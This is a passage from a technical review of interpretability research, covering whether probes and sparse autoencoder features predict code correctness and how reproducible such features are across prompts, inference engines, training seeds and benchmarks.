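For a mean-difference direction with plain prompts, averaging over tokens did better on BigCodeBench, at 71 to 77% compared with 48 to 54% for the last token. On HumanEval, the last token did better, at 65 to 75% compared with 50 to 64% for averaging.

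The main analysis covers the 192 configurations whose training pairs came from the same benchmark as the test. In the next table, the middle column gives the published shares, and the right-hand column gives the average share each term would get if the 192 accuracies were random numbers. This average follows from the number of options for each setting.

| Term | Share of variance | Expected from random numbers |
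|---|---|---|
| Building prompt with testing prompt | 15% | 1.0% |
| Model | 14% | 1.6% |
| Token position with benchmark | 12% | 0.5% |
| Token position with testing prompt and benchmark | 11% | 0.5% |
| Benchmark with model | 7% | 1.6% |
| Method | 7% | 0.5% |
| Token position alone | under 1% | 0.5% |
| Benchmark alone | under 1% | 0.5% |
| All terms that involve the benchmark | 47% | 50% |

The 47% that Ribeiro and colleagues emphasize isn't informative, because half of the possible terms involve the benchmark and random numbers would give about the same total. The analysis also has no separate term for noise, so some of the noise ends up in the terms that combine several factors. The individual terms are much better evidence. For example, the term combining token position and benchmark accounts for 12%, where noise would give about half a percent.

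Method was the only choice with a consistent best option, as the mean difference outperformed PCA on both benchmarks. The choice of model accounted for 51% of the variance on HumanEval and 11% on BigCodeBench. The prompts used to build and test a direction also had to match. On BigCodeBench, a mean-difference direction built with the prompt about correctness and read at the last token scored 63 to 69% when the testing prompt also mentioned correctness, and 37 to 55% when it didn't.

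The source of the training pairs mattered most on BigCodeBench. Accuracy averaged 52% with pairs from BigCodeBench itself, 35% with MBPP+ and 22% with the synthetic tasks, which is no better than guessing. On HumanEval the averages were 50, 43 and 42%.

None of this involves SAE features. An SAE study has all of these settings plus the dictionary and the rule for choosing features, so its results are probably at least as sensitive. Nobody has run a comparable sweep for SAEs.

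### Programs that differ by a single fault

A correct program and a failed attempt usually differ in many ways besides the mistake, such as algorithm, variable names and length. Ribeiro and colleagues expected pairs that differ only in the mistake to give a cleaner direction.

These pairs come from mutation, a software testing technique that puts small faults into working code. The generator has 20 kinds of edit, such as changing `a + b` to `a - b`, `==` to `!=` or `return x` to `return None`, and deleting a statement. It checks types first, so it doesn't subtract one string from another and cause a trivial crash. The pairs include only mutants that failed the benchmark's tests, 27,928 for BigCodeBench and 4,566 for HumanEval.

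Because a direction might still pick up some superficial trace of the edit, they made a second set by having a larger Qwen model rewrite the mutants, for example with different variable names. They kept a rewrite only if it failed in the same way as the original mutant. The table shows mean-difference results averaged over models, prompts and token positions.

| Direction built from | Held-out pairs of the same kind | BigCodeBench, choice of four | HumanEval, choice of four |
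|---|---|---|---|
| The tested benchmark's failed attempts | not tested | 56.7% | 52.8% |
| BigCodeBench mutants | 83.3% | 19.6% | 29.8% |
| BigCodeBench mutants and rewrites | 81.7% | 19.0% | 30.0% |
| HumanEval mutants | 71.6% | 22.2% | 47.6% |
| HumanEval mutants and rewrites | 71.1% | 21.3% | 48.5% |

The directions separated new mutants from their originals well, so the pairs contain a learnable signal. But on BigCodeBench that signal was useless for choosing among independently written programs. On HumanEval the mutants did only slightly worse than failed attempts. The rewrites made almost no difference on either benchmark.

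Part of the BigCodeBench failure came from the rule for choosing the layer, because the layer that best separates mutants is not the one that best ranks independent programs. When Ribeiro and colleagues chose the layer on BigCodeBench's own validation tasks, accuracy rose from 19.6% to 32.9%. The best possible layer would have given 36.8%, still far below the 61.6% for failed attempts.

They conclude that telling a program from a damaged copy of itself is a different skill from judging an independent attempt. That fits the results from the vulnerability probes, which ranked two versions of a function well but labeled single functions badly. They acknowledge that mechanical faults may not resemble the mistakes models make.

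Authorship could be another reason. A direction built from reference solutions and model-written failures, as in the 2025 study, can score well by detecting who wrote the code. A mutant and its original have the same author, so a direction built from mutants can't encode this cue, and its accuracy should drop. For this explanation to hold, the cue would have to be weaker on HumanEval, where the drop was small. Using each direction to rank several programs by the same model would help separate the two explanations.

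### Prompts and software

The prompt affects SAE features as well as dense directions. Mei and Ma (2026), in *Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders*, took 1,000 English prompts and changed each in six ways. Some changes added irrelevant context or a format wrapper around the request, and others edited only punctuation or single words. They compared feature activations at the same words before and after each change. In all 27 SAEs, from eight language models, added context and wrappers changed the activations more than the small edits did.

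Their score covers only the features that changed most and in a consistent direction, so it is weak evidence about a typical feature. But a search for the most extreme feature among hundreds of thousands may well pick a sensitive one. Tahimic and Cheng measured all their features at the end of `# Solution:`. Without testing other endings, they can't tell whether the same features would still rank highest under a different prompt.

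The software that runs the model can also change the labels. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports a test of the same 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on 40 LiveCodeBench problems using several inference engines, the programs that carry out a model's computations. Any two engines produced identical answers on only 2 to 6 problems, and one engine's single and batched modes matched on just 4. The answers diverged where two tokens were almost equally likely, so a tiny rounding difference could change which one was selected.

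Pass rates differed by only a few problems, but a feature study depends on the label of each program. Changing the engine could turn a pass into a failure even if the activation at the last prompt token stayed practically the same.

### One procedure, three studies

Researchers often reuse a published procedure to keep their results comparable, but the procedure can change a lot when reused. One example is the procedure Ferrando and colleagues developed for entity recognition.

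They searched for features that respond to known or unknown names using the separation score at the last token of the name, and separately searched for features that predict wrong answers using the t-statistic at the end of the prompt. They suggested that the same approach would work for other yes-or-no properties and for graded ones.

Tahimic and Cheng kept the 50/10/40 split, the 2% filter, both statistics, and steering and direction removal. But they also made several changes:

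- The label became whether one program passes its tests. Ferrando and colleagues counted a name as known if the model got at least two facts right and unknown if it got all of them wrong, and discarded the names in between. With one program per task, there is no group in between to discard.
- The separation score moved from a name in the text to the end of the prompt.
- The features no longer had to work on every type of example. Ferrando and colleagues had required this, and later also checked the chosen features on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.
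- One control feature from another layer replaced ten random ones from the same layer.

Tahimic and Cheng got much weaker results, but they changed all of this at once, so it's impossible to tell which change was responsible. Code correctness may have no clear feature, or the reduced procedure may be unable to find one.

Vasson and colleagues kept the two interventions but changed how they searched for features. They ranked features by AUROC on training pairs, then used validation pairs to choose one of the top 64. They went back to using ten random features from the same layer. Like Tahimic and Cheng, they scored programs on MBPP tests that the model could see in its prompt, which is a weakness of both experiments.

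### A concrete protocol

A study of whether SAE features predict or change test results could use the following steps.

1. Save the exact versions of the model, SAE, benchmark and inference engine, along with the number format, batch size and full text of the prompt. *On the Opportunities and Challenges of Prefill-to-Autoregressive Cross-Model Transfer* (2026) describes a small example, in which the prompt format for LiveCodeBench comes from a pinned version of the benchmark's code.
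2. Generate ten programs per task at one temperature. Label them with tests that don't appear in the prompt, and save the type of each error.
3. Split the data by task before looking at any activations, keeping near-duplicates together. Use one part to choose features, another to set thresholds and steering strengths, and the rest for the final test.
4. Write down the rules for choosing the layer, token and feature. Run the whole search again with shuffled labels, perhaps 100 times, to see how high the best feature scores by chance.
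5. Compare the chosen feature with a constant answer, prompt length, task difficulty and a dense probe on the same activations.
6. Choose the steering strength by the net number of programs it repairs, and state it as a share of the activation's typical length.
7. Repeat each intervention with random features from the same layer that are active about as often, using a push of the same length.
8. Write down the main metric and the expected result, then run the final test once.

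Before step 6, it's worth checking that steering with a strength of zero reproduces the unsteered output token by token. Vasson and colleagues did this in their smaller steering experiment and had to exclude one of twelve combinations of model and role because the outputs didn't match. They also couldn't explain many of the strengths recorded for their larger experiment. Saving all settings automatically should prevent this problem.

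Ten random features are too few for step 7. If the chosen feature were no different from the random ones, it would still beat all ten 1 time in 11 (9%). With 19 random features, the chance falls to 5%, and with 99 it falls to 1%.

The number of tasks also needs planning. Tahimic and Cheng's steering changed the result for 28 of 388 tasks, or 7%. At that rate, the 95% margin of error on the net change is about 2.7 percentage points. Reducing it to one point would take roughly 2,800 tasks, almost three times as many as MBPP contains. Generating several programs per task would also help, but less than adding tasks, because programs for the same task tend to pass or fail together.

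Other researchers already follow parts of this protocol. *Oracle Gap and Signal Fidelity* (2026), a study of ways to choose among candidate answers, registered its expectations before the full run and reported which held. It also committed in advance to reporting how many answers each method fixed and how many it harmed, using the same denominators throughout.

Tan, He and colleagues (2026), in *SAEScientist-Bench*, froze most of an SAE experiment to compare how well AI agents choose features. An agent gets a concept, such as Portuguese text, and searches the 131,072 features in one layer of Gemma 2 9B's chat version. It can test features on texts that it writes itself, but it can't see the evaluation texts or the feature that experts chose. After it submits one feature, the evaluation software steers the model with it, and a language model rates from 0 to 4 how strongly the output expresses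 the concept. The steering score is

100 × max(0, (T_feature − max(T_unsteered, T_random)) / 4)

where each T is an average rating and T_random comes from a random direction of the same length. With ratings of 2.5 for the feature, 0.2 without steering and 0.5 for the random direction, the score is 50. The best agent averaged 31 over 20 concepts, compared with 58 for the experts' features.

Because the model, dictionary and evaluation texts are fixed, most of this gap should come from the choice of feature. Steering strength could also contribute, because Tan and colleagues calibrated it on five separate prompts for the agents' features but kept a preset value for the experts'. The formula also turns negative results into zeros, so even useless features would average slightly above zero. The evaluation records damage to the output separately but doesn't include it directly in the score. A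 score for code would have to include it, because steering often breaks programs.

### The case against a shared pipeline

Studies that use the same pipeline also share its mistakes. The visible MBPP tests, for example, have already carried over from one study to the next. Agreement between such studies is weaker evidence than it appears, because they may all be wrong for the same reason.

Applying the same step to every SAE can also distort the comparison. *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?* (2026) describes an evaluation that keeps only the k strongest features of every SAE, including SAEs trained with another rule. If k is 64 and a JumpReLU SAE has 120 active features on a complicated token, the evaluation discards 56 features that the SAE would normally use. A poor reconstruction may then result from the evaluation rather than the SAE.

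Ribeiro and colleagues' results are the strongest argument against fixing every setting. A pipeline that always reads the last token would make correctness look weakly represented on BigCodeBench, and one that always averages over tokens would do the same on HumanEval. They advise tuning the token position and prompt for each model and benchmark instead of following "a fixed recipe".

A fixed pipeline can follow their advice if it fixes the rule for making a choice instead of the choice itself. For example, every study can use the token position that works best on its validation tasks, even if that position differs between studies. Such a rule also leaves less room for picking a position after seeing the test results.

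Tuning on validation tasks won't reveal a flaw that affects all the tasks, so the visible tests and the common TopK step need a different remedy. Researchers can keep the rest of the pipeline fixed and change one part at a time, for example by hiding the tests, so that they can attribute any change in the result to that part.

Changing one setting at a time from one of Ribeiro and colleagues' configurations would take 12 runs instead of 576, but it would leave most combinations untested. If the starting configuration used BigCodeBench, those runs would show that averaging over tokens works better, but not that the opposite is true on HumanEval.

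A compromise would be to test all combinations of the settings known to interact and vary the others one at a time. Here, crossing the two prompts, the token position and the benchmark takes 24 runs. Changing the method, the source of training pairs and the model separately on each benchmark adds 12. These 36 runs would cover all the large effects in the variance table. An SAE study would have to repeat at least some of them with a second dictionary.

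## Whether features reproduce when the autoencoder changes

Two teams can use the same model, prompts, tests and selection rule and still disagree about whether a single feature predicts failed code, because their dictionaries divide up the same activations differently. Suppose one dictionary has a feature for tasks with tricky empty inputs, active on 40% of failing tasks and 10% of passing ones. Used as a yes-or-no signal, it has an AUROC of 0.65. Another dictionary splits these cases evenly between a feature for empty lists and one for empty strings, each active on 20% of failing tasks and 5% of passing ones. The best single feature then has an AUROC of 0.575.

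### Public dictionaries

Most researchers avoid part of this problem by using published SAEs. Many of the experiments on code use Gemma Scope, which covers the Gemma 2 models, and Gemma Scope 2 covers the newer Gemma 3 models. Llama Scope has 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, with about 32,000 or 128,000 features each. In May 2026 Alibaba's Qwen Team released *Qwen-Scope*, which has 544 SAEs for the layers of seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, with every layer included. The team trained them on its own pretraining data, which outsiders can't inspect.

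A shared dictionary lets two teams refer to the same feature. On Neuronpedia's *Qwen3.5-27B* (2026) page, for example, visitors look up a feature by model, dictionary and index number. An index identifies a feature only within its dictionary, so feature 5441 in a 16,384-feature dictionary has no connection with feature 5441 in a larger dictionary for the same layer.

Researchers who use the same dictionary also share any quirks of its training run. Paulo and Belrose (2026) report in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that, according to Google DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, which determines the initial weights. Researchers therefore can't tell from the release which of its features would survive a change of seed.

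Comparisons within a release can also be ambiguous. For most of its models, *Qwen-Scope* has two dictionaries per layer that differ only in whether 50 or 100 features are active per token. For its two mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights on each token, the dictionary with 100 active features is also four times as large. If that dictionary predicts failures better, the reason could be either its size or its number of active features.

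### Dictionaries trained on code

A general-purpose SAE may lack features for concepts that are rare in its training text, such as off-by-one errors. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in Sparse Autoencoders*, using artificial data with ten groups of 80 concepts. The most common group appeared ten times as often as the rarest. An SAE with only 80 features divided them among the groups roughly in proportion to each group's frequency raised to the power 1.34. By that formula, the most common group gets about 36 features and the rarest fewer than two.

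Even when a rare concept has a feature, that feature may differ between training runs. In a small Pythia model, Song and colleagues found that the rarest features had an average similarity of 0.51 to their counterparts in another run, compared with 0.96 for the most frequent features.

Training autoencoders on code should help, as Tilde Research assumed when it built the dictionaries for Sieve. The newer *Qwen3.8-27B-Scope (code-domain SAE suite)* covers all 64 layers of Qwen3.8-27B with 40,960 features per layer. Its developers trained it on 110 million tokens of code, some of it written by Qwen3.8-27B, to get features for training a draft model. A draft model is a small model that predicts the next few tokens so that the large one only has to check them. Masking the 1,000 most code-related features reduced the acceptance of these predictions by 18.3%, while masking random features had almost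 no effect.

So the selected features carry information that helps predict the next tokens of code, which is different from information about whether the program works. Specialization also made the SAEs worse at reconstructing activations on the model's reasoning text. The final versions lost 16% on the developers' reconstruction measure, compared with 8.5% for versions saved after 50 million tokens. The developers don't report a comparison with a general-purpose dictionary on passing and failing programs, which a study of code correctness would need.

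### Matching features between runs

Features have no natural order, so two SAEs could learn identical features and number them differently. To compare two runs, researchers first have to pair up the features, usually by the cosine similarity of their directions. It is 1 for directions that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. Here is an invented example with three features from each run:

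| | Run B, feature 1 | Run B, feature 2 | Run B, feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run A, feature 1 | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Run A, feature 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Run A, feature 3 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

Matching each feature in run A to its nearest neighbour in run B pairs both feature 1 and feature 2 with feature 1 in run B. The Hungarian algorithm finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity, which in this example pairs features with the same number. With a threshold of 0.7, features 1 and 2 recur under both methods and feature 3 does not.

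Paulo and Belrose use a stricter rule. They match features between SAEs once by their decoder directions and again by their encoder rows, which determine when a feature fires. A feature counts as shared only if it has the same partner in both matchings and both similarities are at least 0.7. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports this strict count alongside a looser one based on nearest neighbours in the decoder.

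Even under the strict rule, matched features may not be interchangeable. A cosine of 0.7 is an angle of about 46 degrees, so two matched directions may share only about half of their squared length. They are still far closer than two random directions would be in a space with thousands of dimensions.

### How many features recur

Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same text in the same order and changed only the seed. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, did this on a larger scale, with 96 runs on one layer of GPT-2. They called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other runs contained a decoder direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to its own, and unstable if at most 5% did.

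| Model and place | Features | Rule | Share that recur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, one MLP | 32,768 | Strict match between two runs | 42% |
| Llama 3 8B, one MLP | about 131,000 | Strict match between two runs | 30% |
| GPT-2, layer 7 | 16,384 | Stable across runs | 45–52% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 16,384 | Stable across runs | 65% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | 16,384 | Stable across runs | 56% |
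| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 16,384 | Stable across runs | 68% |

The Gemma results are the most relevant to Tahimic and Cheng, who used dictionaries of the same size for the same model. Only 0.5% of features were unstable at layer 18, which is next to the layer of their failure feature. That is fairly reassuring, but it isn't evidence about feature 5441 itself. Gerasimov and colleagues trained TopK SAEs on a different text collection, and Tahimic and Cheng selected their feature from hundreds of thousands of candidates, so it may not be typical.

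More training makes features more stable only up to a point. In GPT-2, the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8% even after 10 billion training tokens.

The studies disagree about which kind of SAE reproduces best. Paulo and Belrose found ReLU SAEs more stable than TopK ones, as did Gerasimov and colleagues, but Song and colleagues ranked TopK higher. The disagreement may be partly due to different measures. Song and colleagues averaged the similarity of all matched pairs instead of counting those above a threshold, so rare, badly matched features lower a dictionary's score. They also tuned each type of SAE to maximize its score. Their figure of about 0.80 for TopK is an average similarity, so it doesn't mean that 80% of features recur.

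Gerasimov and colleagues switched off groups of features in GPT-2 and measured the damage to the reconstruction and to the model's predictions. Switching off stable features did much more damage, even when the researchers switched off four times as many unstable ones to make up for their firing less often. Automatic descriptions of unstable features were often about spelling, such as 'the substring "Tro" at the start of words'. The word "substring" appeared in 39% of the descriptions of unstable features, compared with 11% for stable features.

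### Why a subspace can be stable when its features are not

When a feature fails to recur, the new run may still have captured the same information with different directions. For example, two SAEs could cover the same plane in activation space, one with directions at 0, 120 and 240 degrees and the other with directions at 60, 180 and 300 degrees. Either set can rebuild any point in the plane exactly with at most two active features. But the closest directions from the two sets are 60 degrees apart, a cosine of 0.5, so no feature recurs under the 0.7 rule.

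Gerasimov and colleagues produced this effect with artificial data. They gave SAEs 100 known features in 32 dimensions, with 20 of the features in a single plane. The other 80 reappeared in nearly every run, but those 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, the main directions of one run's unstable features accounted for another run's unstable features almost as well as the second run's own main directions did.

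These regions are large, though. By the authors' measure of effective dimension, the unstable features in GPT-2 span roughly 450 to 500 of the 768 dimensions, compared with about 620 for the stable ones. Finding that such a region recurs is therefore much less informative than finding that a single direction does. The authors also say that basis ambiguity, the choice between equally good sets of directions, may not explain every unstable feature.

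A signal for code correctness could be in a region like this. The best single feature would then change from seed to seed and might predict correctness poorly every time, while a probe on a group of features or on the whole activation could perform consistently. The drop Vasson and colleagues saw when they went from 64 features to one fits this explanation, but they used only one dictionary per layer, so they couldn't test it.

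### Removing a matched feature

Features with similar directions may not have similar effects. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, removed a feature's contribution from a model, separately removed the contribution of the matching feature from an autoencoder trained with another seed, and compared the changes in the model's output. The models were DINOv2 and SigLIP, which process images, so the results may not carry over to language models.

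If Δ is the change from removing the original feature and Δ′ the change from removing its match, the error is

‖Δ′ − Δ‖² / ‖Δ‖²

with both parts summed over a set of images. A pair passed if the error was at most 0.25. For example, a match that changes the output in the right way but only half as much has an error of exactly 0.25.

| Model and layer | Features | All matched pairs that pass | Pairs with both cosines above 0.7 that pass |
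|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6 | 6,144 | 304 of 2,560 (12%) | 304 of 512 (59%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11 | 6,144 | 1,057 of 2,560 (41%) | 1,057 of 1,338 (79%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11 | 3,072 | 1,790 of 2,560 (70%) | 1,790 of 2,016 (89%) |

When Li shuffled the matches among the trained features, no pair passed. The 0.7 rule is therefore a useful filter, but 11 to 41% of the pairs that meet it still fail.

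A formula for the error at the edited layer, before later layers process the change, shows why. It is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine between the two directions, ρ measures how well the two features' activations agree across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. If the strengths are equal (r = 1) and both c and ρ are 0.9, the error is 2 − 2 × 0.81 = 0.38, which is too high. With c at 0.7, the error can't fall below 0.51 even if the features fire on exactly the same tokens. Applying the 0.25 limit to this formula predicted the outcome incorrectly for only 23 to 34 of the 2,560 pairs in each setting, so researchers can screen matches cheaply before running the rest of the model.

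An experiment may need a feature's activations, its direction, or both to reproduce in a new autoencoder. A failure alarm uses only the activations, so the new feature has to fire on the same tasks. Constant steering and direction removal use only the direction, so a close match in direction is enough. Conditional clamping, which Karvonen and colleagues used to suppress regexes, needs both to match.

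### Good scores without the same features

Developers often judge an SAE by how well it reconstructs activations and performs on standard tests. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) found that an SAE's scores can come close to those of a fully trained SAE long before its features do. The paper compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference trained on 500 million. On Gemma 2 2B, reconstruction was close to the reference's with 5 million tokens and very close with 25 million.

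| Training tokens | BatchTopK, strict matches with the reference | ReLU, strict matches with the reference |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2% | 28% |
| 25 million | 17% | 41% |
| 50 million | 29% | 47% |

Many features had a recognizable partner earlier than this. With 5 million tokens, the encoder and decoder matchings chose the same partner for 67% of BatchTopK features, but most of the directions were too far apart to count as strict matches. Features paired by both matchings can still respond to different things. In one such pair from the ReLU SAEs, the small-data feature responded to medical topics, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical expressions and code.

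These numbers probably don't measure the effect of a new seed. In two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues list, the feature has the same index in both SAEs. That would be very unlikely if the SAEs had started from different random weights, so they probably started from the same ones. If so, some of the agreement comes from the shared starting weights, and SAEs with different seeds might agree less.

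*Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, reports an extreme case in which, with limited computing power, reconstruction seemed to have stopped improving while the similarity between autoencoders trained with different seeds was still within 1.5% of what random dictionaries would give.

This is a reason for caution with the SAEs for Qwen3.8-27B, which were trained on 110 million tokens of code. That may be enough, since code is more uniform than web text, but good reconstruction alone wouldn't show that it is.

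### How reliable is SAEBench?

SAEBench is the most widely used set of tests for comparing SAEs. Chanin (May 2026) audited six of its tests in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*. One check ran each test five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, changing only the random seed. The last column below shows how far apart two single scores must be before the difference is unlikely to be noise.

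| Test | What it measures | Average score | Reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, one feature | Classification of texts on 5 datasets | 0.722 | 0.035 |
| sae-probes, one feature | Classification of texts on 113 datasets | 0.763 | 0.004 |
| Automatic interpretation | Whether descriptions predict when features fire | 0.839 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, disentanglement | Whether an edit changes one attribute and leaves others alone | 0.706 | 0.004 |
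| Spurious correlation removal, 10 features | Whether removing features reduces a classifier's bias | 0.174 | 0.031 |
| Targeted probe perturbation, 50 features | Whether removing features harms one classifier and spares related ones | 0.094 | 0.083 |

For targeted probe perturbation, the noise is almost as large as the score. More seriously, when 500 features were removed, scores on both this test and spurious correlation removal fell as the SAEs trained, as though training made them worse. Chanin recommends not using either test to evaluate SAEs.

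The other tests can distinguish very different SAEs but are less reliable for similar ones. Chanin trained four variants of one design, each with three seeds. Only seven of 34 measures clearly separated the variants, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. On several tests, including one-feature sparse probing, a different variant scored best with each seed, so a developer who trained each variant once would have chosen among them more or less by chance.

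Gerasimov and colleagues built a more stable SAE by pooling the features that recurred most often across seeds. It scored 0.850 on automatic interpretation, compared with 0.818 for a standard SAE, and 0.673 on one-feature sparse probing, compared with 0.656. It scored slightly lower than the standard SAE on the two tests that Chanin rejects. Only the gain in automatic interpretation exceeds Chanin's threshold. This check is rough because the thresholds come from a different SAE and model, but it supports Gerasimov and colleagues' more modest conclusion that pooling made the features more stable without much loss elsewhere.

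### How much description scores vary

Chanin found that description scores from automatic interpretation have a noise level of about 0.5% when averaged over many features. In July 2026, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues looked at individual features in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* and found much less stability.

One study compared three SAE designs and also changed four parts of the scoring pipeline: the text collection, the random draw of example passages, the language model that writes the descriptions, and the wording of each description. In both language models tested, the pipeline choices together accounted for more of the variation in scores than the SAE design did. On Pythia 160M, for one common score, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variation and the design for less than 7%. The figure for design is imprecise because the study compared only three designs, but the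 gap is large.

The list of best-described features also changed with the text used to score them. Scoring the same features on two general collections of web text produced top-ten lists that overlapped less than chance would predict. Randomly drawing new passages from the same collection was often enough to change the list. Someone who picks the ten best-described features for closer study could therefore get an almost entirely different ten by repeating the procedure.

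One of their collections was code from GitHub. A feature that scores well on web text and badly on code may have a different use in code, so the difference in scores isn't necessarily noise. For a study of programs, it makes sense to write and score the descriptions on code, and to repeat the sampling several times.

A high description score also doesn't show that a feature would recur in another SAE. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has learned nothing. The feature descriptions could still get high scores, but very few features reappeared across seeds, a failure that can be detected by training a second SAE.

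### What "feature 5441 at layer 19" refers to

Tahimic and Cheng's claim that feature 5441 at layer 19 detects errors applies only to one column of one Gemma Scope dictionary. To extend it to Gemma 2 2B itself, a researcher would have to find the feature again in a dictionary trained from another seed.

Testing whether feature 5441 reproduces requires one or more new SAEs for layer 19, with the same settings and training text as far as possible. The researcher would look for a matching feature in each new SAE using both the encoder and the decoder, check that the two features' activations correlate on MBPP prompts, and measure the match's AUROC on the held-out tasks. Repeating the whole search in each new SAE, without reference to feature 5441, would also be worthwhile. If the search usually selects the feature that matches 5441, the selection is stable as well as the feature.

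If there is no match, a probe on a group of features from the new dictionary might still predict failures equally well. Layer 19 would then contain the information, but no single feature could be called an "error detector". If the group fails too, while a dense probe on the same activations succeeds, the new SAE has probably lost the information.

Finding the feature again would not show what it means, because a feature that responds only to the prompt format could easily recur with every seed.
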